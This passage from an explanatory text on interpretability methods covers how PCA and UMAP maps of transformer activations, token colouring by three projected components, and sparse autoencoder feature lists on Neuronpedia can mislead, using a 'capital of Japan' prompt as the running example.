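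In a map of the seven positions in the Japan prompt, such a vector would hide the other six. Suppose the marker's vector has a length of 1,000 and the others each have a length of 20. The marker then contributes 1,000,000 of the total squared length of 1,002,400, or 99.8%. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide that runs from 0 to 1,000, the other six points lie within 20 pixels of zero.

Ning and colleagues therefore usually left out the first position. For some maps, they also scaled the vectors to length 1, because the longer vectors in later layers would otherwise dominate. To reduce clutter, they averaged over texts or over positions. Each choice removes something a reader might look for. For example, after averaging over 128 texts, a point no longer represents a particular token.

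Their main finding is that attention outputs and MLP outputs occupy separate regions of the map in the middle layers of both models. The separation also appeared with UMAP, another projection, on 500,000 unaveraged vectors, so averaging did not create it. This does not show that attention and MLPs represent different features, because each sublayer may add a constant vector to its output for every text, and different constants would be enough to separate the groups. Subtracting each sublayer's average before making the map would test this.

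To keep neighbours together, UMAP gives every pair of vectors a number $v_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which is high for close neighbours, and every pair of points on the map a similar number $m_{ij}$. It then moves the points to reduce

$$\sum_{i<j}\left[v_{ij}\ln\frac{v_{ij}}{m_{ij}} + (1 - v_{ij})\ln\frac{1 - v_{ij}}{1 - m_{ij}}\right]$$

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other points apart. A UMAP map can show groups that PCA misses, but its axes have no meaning, and the distance between two groups is not a reliable measure of how different they are. The settings for the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between points can also change the map. Ning and colleagues used PCA rather than UMAP to study the shapes that token positions form, because UMAP does not preserve shapes well.

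A useful map for the Japan prompt would need many more prompts, such as "The capital of X is" for 100 countries, with one point for each prompt's final token. If Japan's point were near those for South Korea and China, a reader could conclude that the model represents these prompts similarly in the directions shown, but could not tell from the map that the model was about to output "Tokyo".

### Three components as one colour

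Projecting each token's activation to three numbers gives a way to colour the text. Min-max scaling across all tokens puts each number between 0 and 1, and the three results set the amounts of red, green and blue. A token with the scaled values (1, 0, 0) is pure red, and one with (0.9, 0.1, 0) is nearly the same red. Tokens with similar colours have similar positions in the projection. Unlike the colours in an ordinary activation picture, these do not show how large an activation is, and no single colour bar can explain them.

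ncut-pytorch's *Gallery llama3* contains code that does this for Llama-3-8B and a text about ten animals. For each layer, it first computes 20 numbers per token that reflect which tokens have similar activations. It then reduces these to three with t-SNE, another method that keeps neighbours together, and prints each word on its colour. Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream each get their own picture.

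The code fits a separate projection for every layer and every kind of activation. If "giraffe" is green in layer 3 and purple in layer 4, its activation need not have changed, because the second projection may have put the same group of tokens in a different place. Readers can therefore compare colours only within one picture. Fitting one projection to all layers together would make colours comparable between layers, though differences between layers might then use up most of the colour range.

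If "J" and "apan" get similar colours in the Japan prompt, it would be worth comparing their full vectors, because they may be similar only in the three numbers that determine the colours.

### Lists of features

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. For each feature $i$, it computes a strength $f_i$, which is zero for most features, and multiplies it by a direction $d_i$ of length 1:

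$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Training looks for weights that reconstruct $h$ well with low total strength. A common objective is

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. The collection can have many more entries than the vector has coordinates, which makes it a natural tool for superposition.

The list also depends on the autoencoder. In the earlier two-coordinate example, French legal text has the vector (0.5, 0.87), which is the sum of the directions for "French" and "legal". An autoencoder can describe it with these two features, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. If it has room for a separate "French legal text" feature in that same direction, it needs only that feature at strength 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second scores better on the training objective because its total strength is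 lower. A reader who looks for "French" in the list would then not find it, even though the text is French.

The reconstruction error, $h - \hat h$, is the part of the activation that the features leave out. If a vector has a length of 20 and the error accounts for 10% of its squared length, the error has a length of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 400} \approx 6.3$, which is more than a feature with a strength of 5 contributes. A feature list that doesn't report the error can look complete when something important is missing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn of "unpredictable coverage gaps", where an autoencoder has no feature for something the model represents.

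Sparse autoencoder features come without names, so a person or a language model labels each one after looking at texts that strongly activate it. A convincing label doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful, because autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produce features that get convincing labels. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites the difficulty of interpreting sparse autoencoder outputs as a reason to use sentences instead. Research on sparse autoencoders continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new variant.

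Neuronpedia has more than 50 million features and other directions, and its page for each one helps readers check a label:

| Part of the page | What it shows | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Top activations | texts where the feature is strongest | what the label should cover |
| Top logits | words that the feature's direction makes more likely | a possible effect on the output |
| Activation density | how often the feature is active | a feature too common for a narrow label |
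| Live test | the feature's strength on the reader's own text | cases where the label is wrong |

The top logits apply the logit lens to the feature's direction instead of an activation, so they can be misleading for features in early layers. The top activations show only the feature's strongest responses. A feature labelled "capital cities" might also respond weakly to "capital letters", which a reader could check by typing the phrase into the live test.

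Neuronpedia's list of models includes Llama-3.1-8B but not Llama-2-7B, so a reader would have to switch models to get a feature list for the Japan prompt. At the last token, the list might look like this (the labels and strengths are invented):

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Japan and Japanese places | 9 |
| capital cities | 6 |
| "is" before a name | 4 |

If an autoencoder finds features for Japan and capitals in a vector, the vector contains directions that are also active in other texts about those subjects. If "Tokyo" is missing, the autoencoder may have no such feature, or the information may be in the reconstruction error. The model may therefore have already computed the answer, and applying a lens to the same vector might show this.

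To test whether the model's answer depends on the Japan feature, a researcher can subtract only that feature's contribution, $9\,d_{\text{Japan}}$, from the original vector $h$ and see whether "Tokyo" becomes less likely. Subtracting it from the reconstruction $\hat h$ instead would also remove the reconstruction error, so a change in the answer might have nothing to do with Japan.
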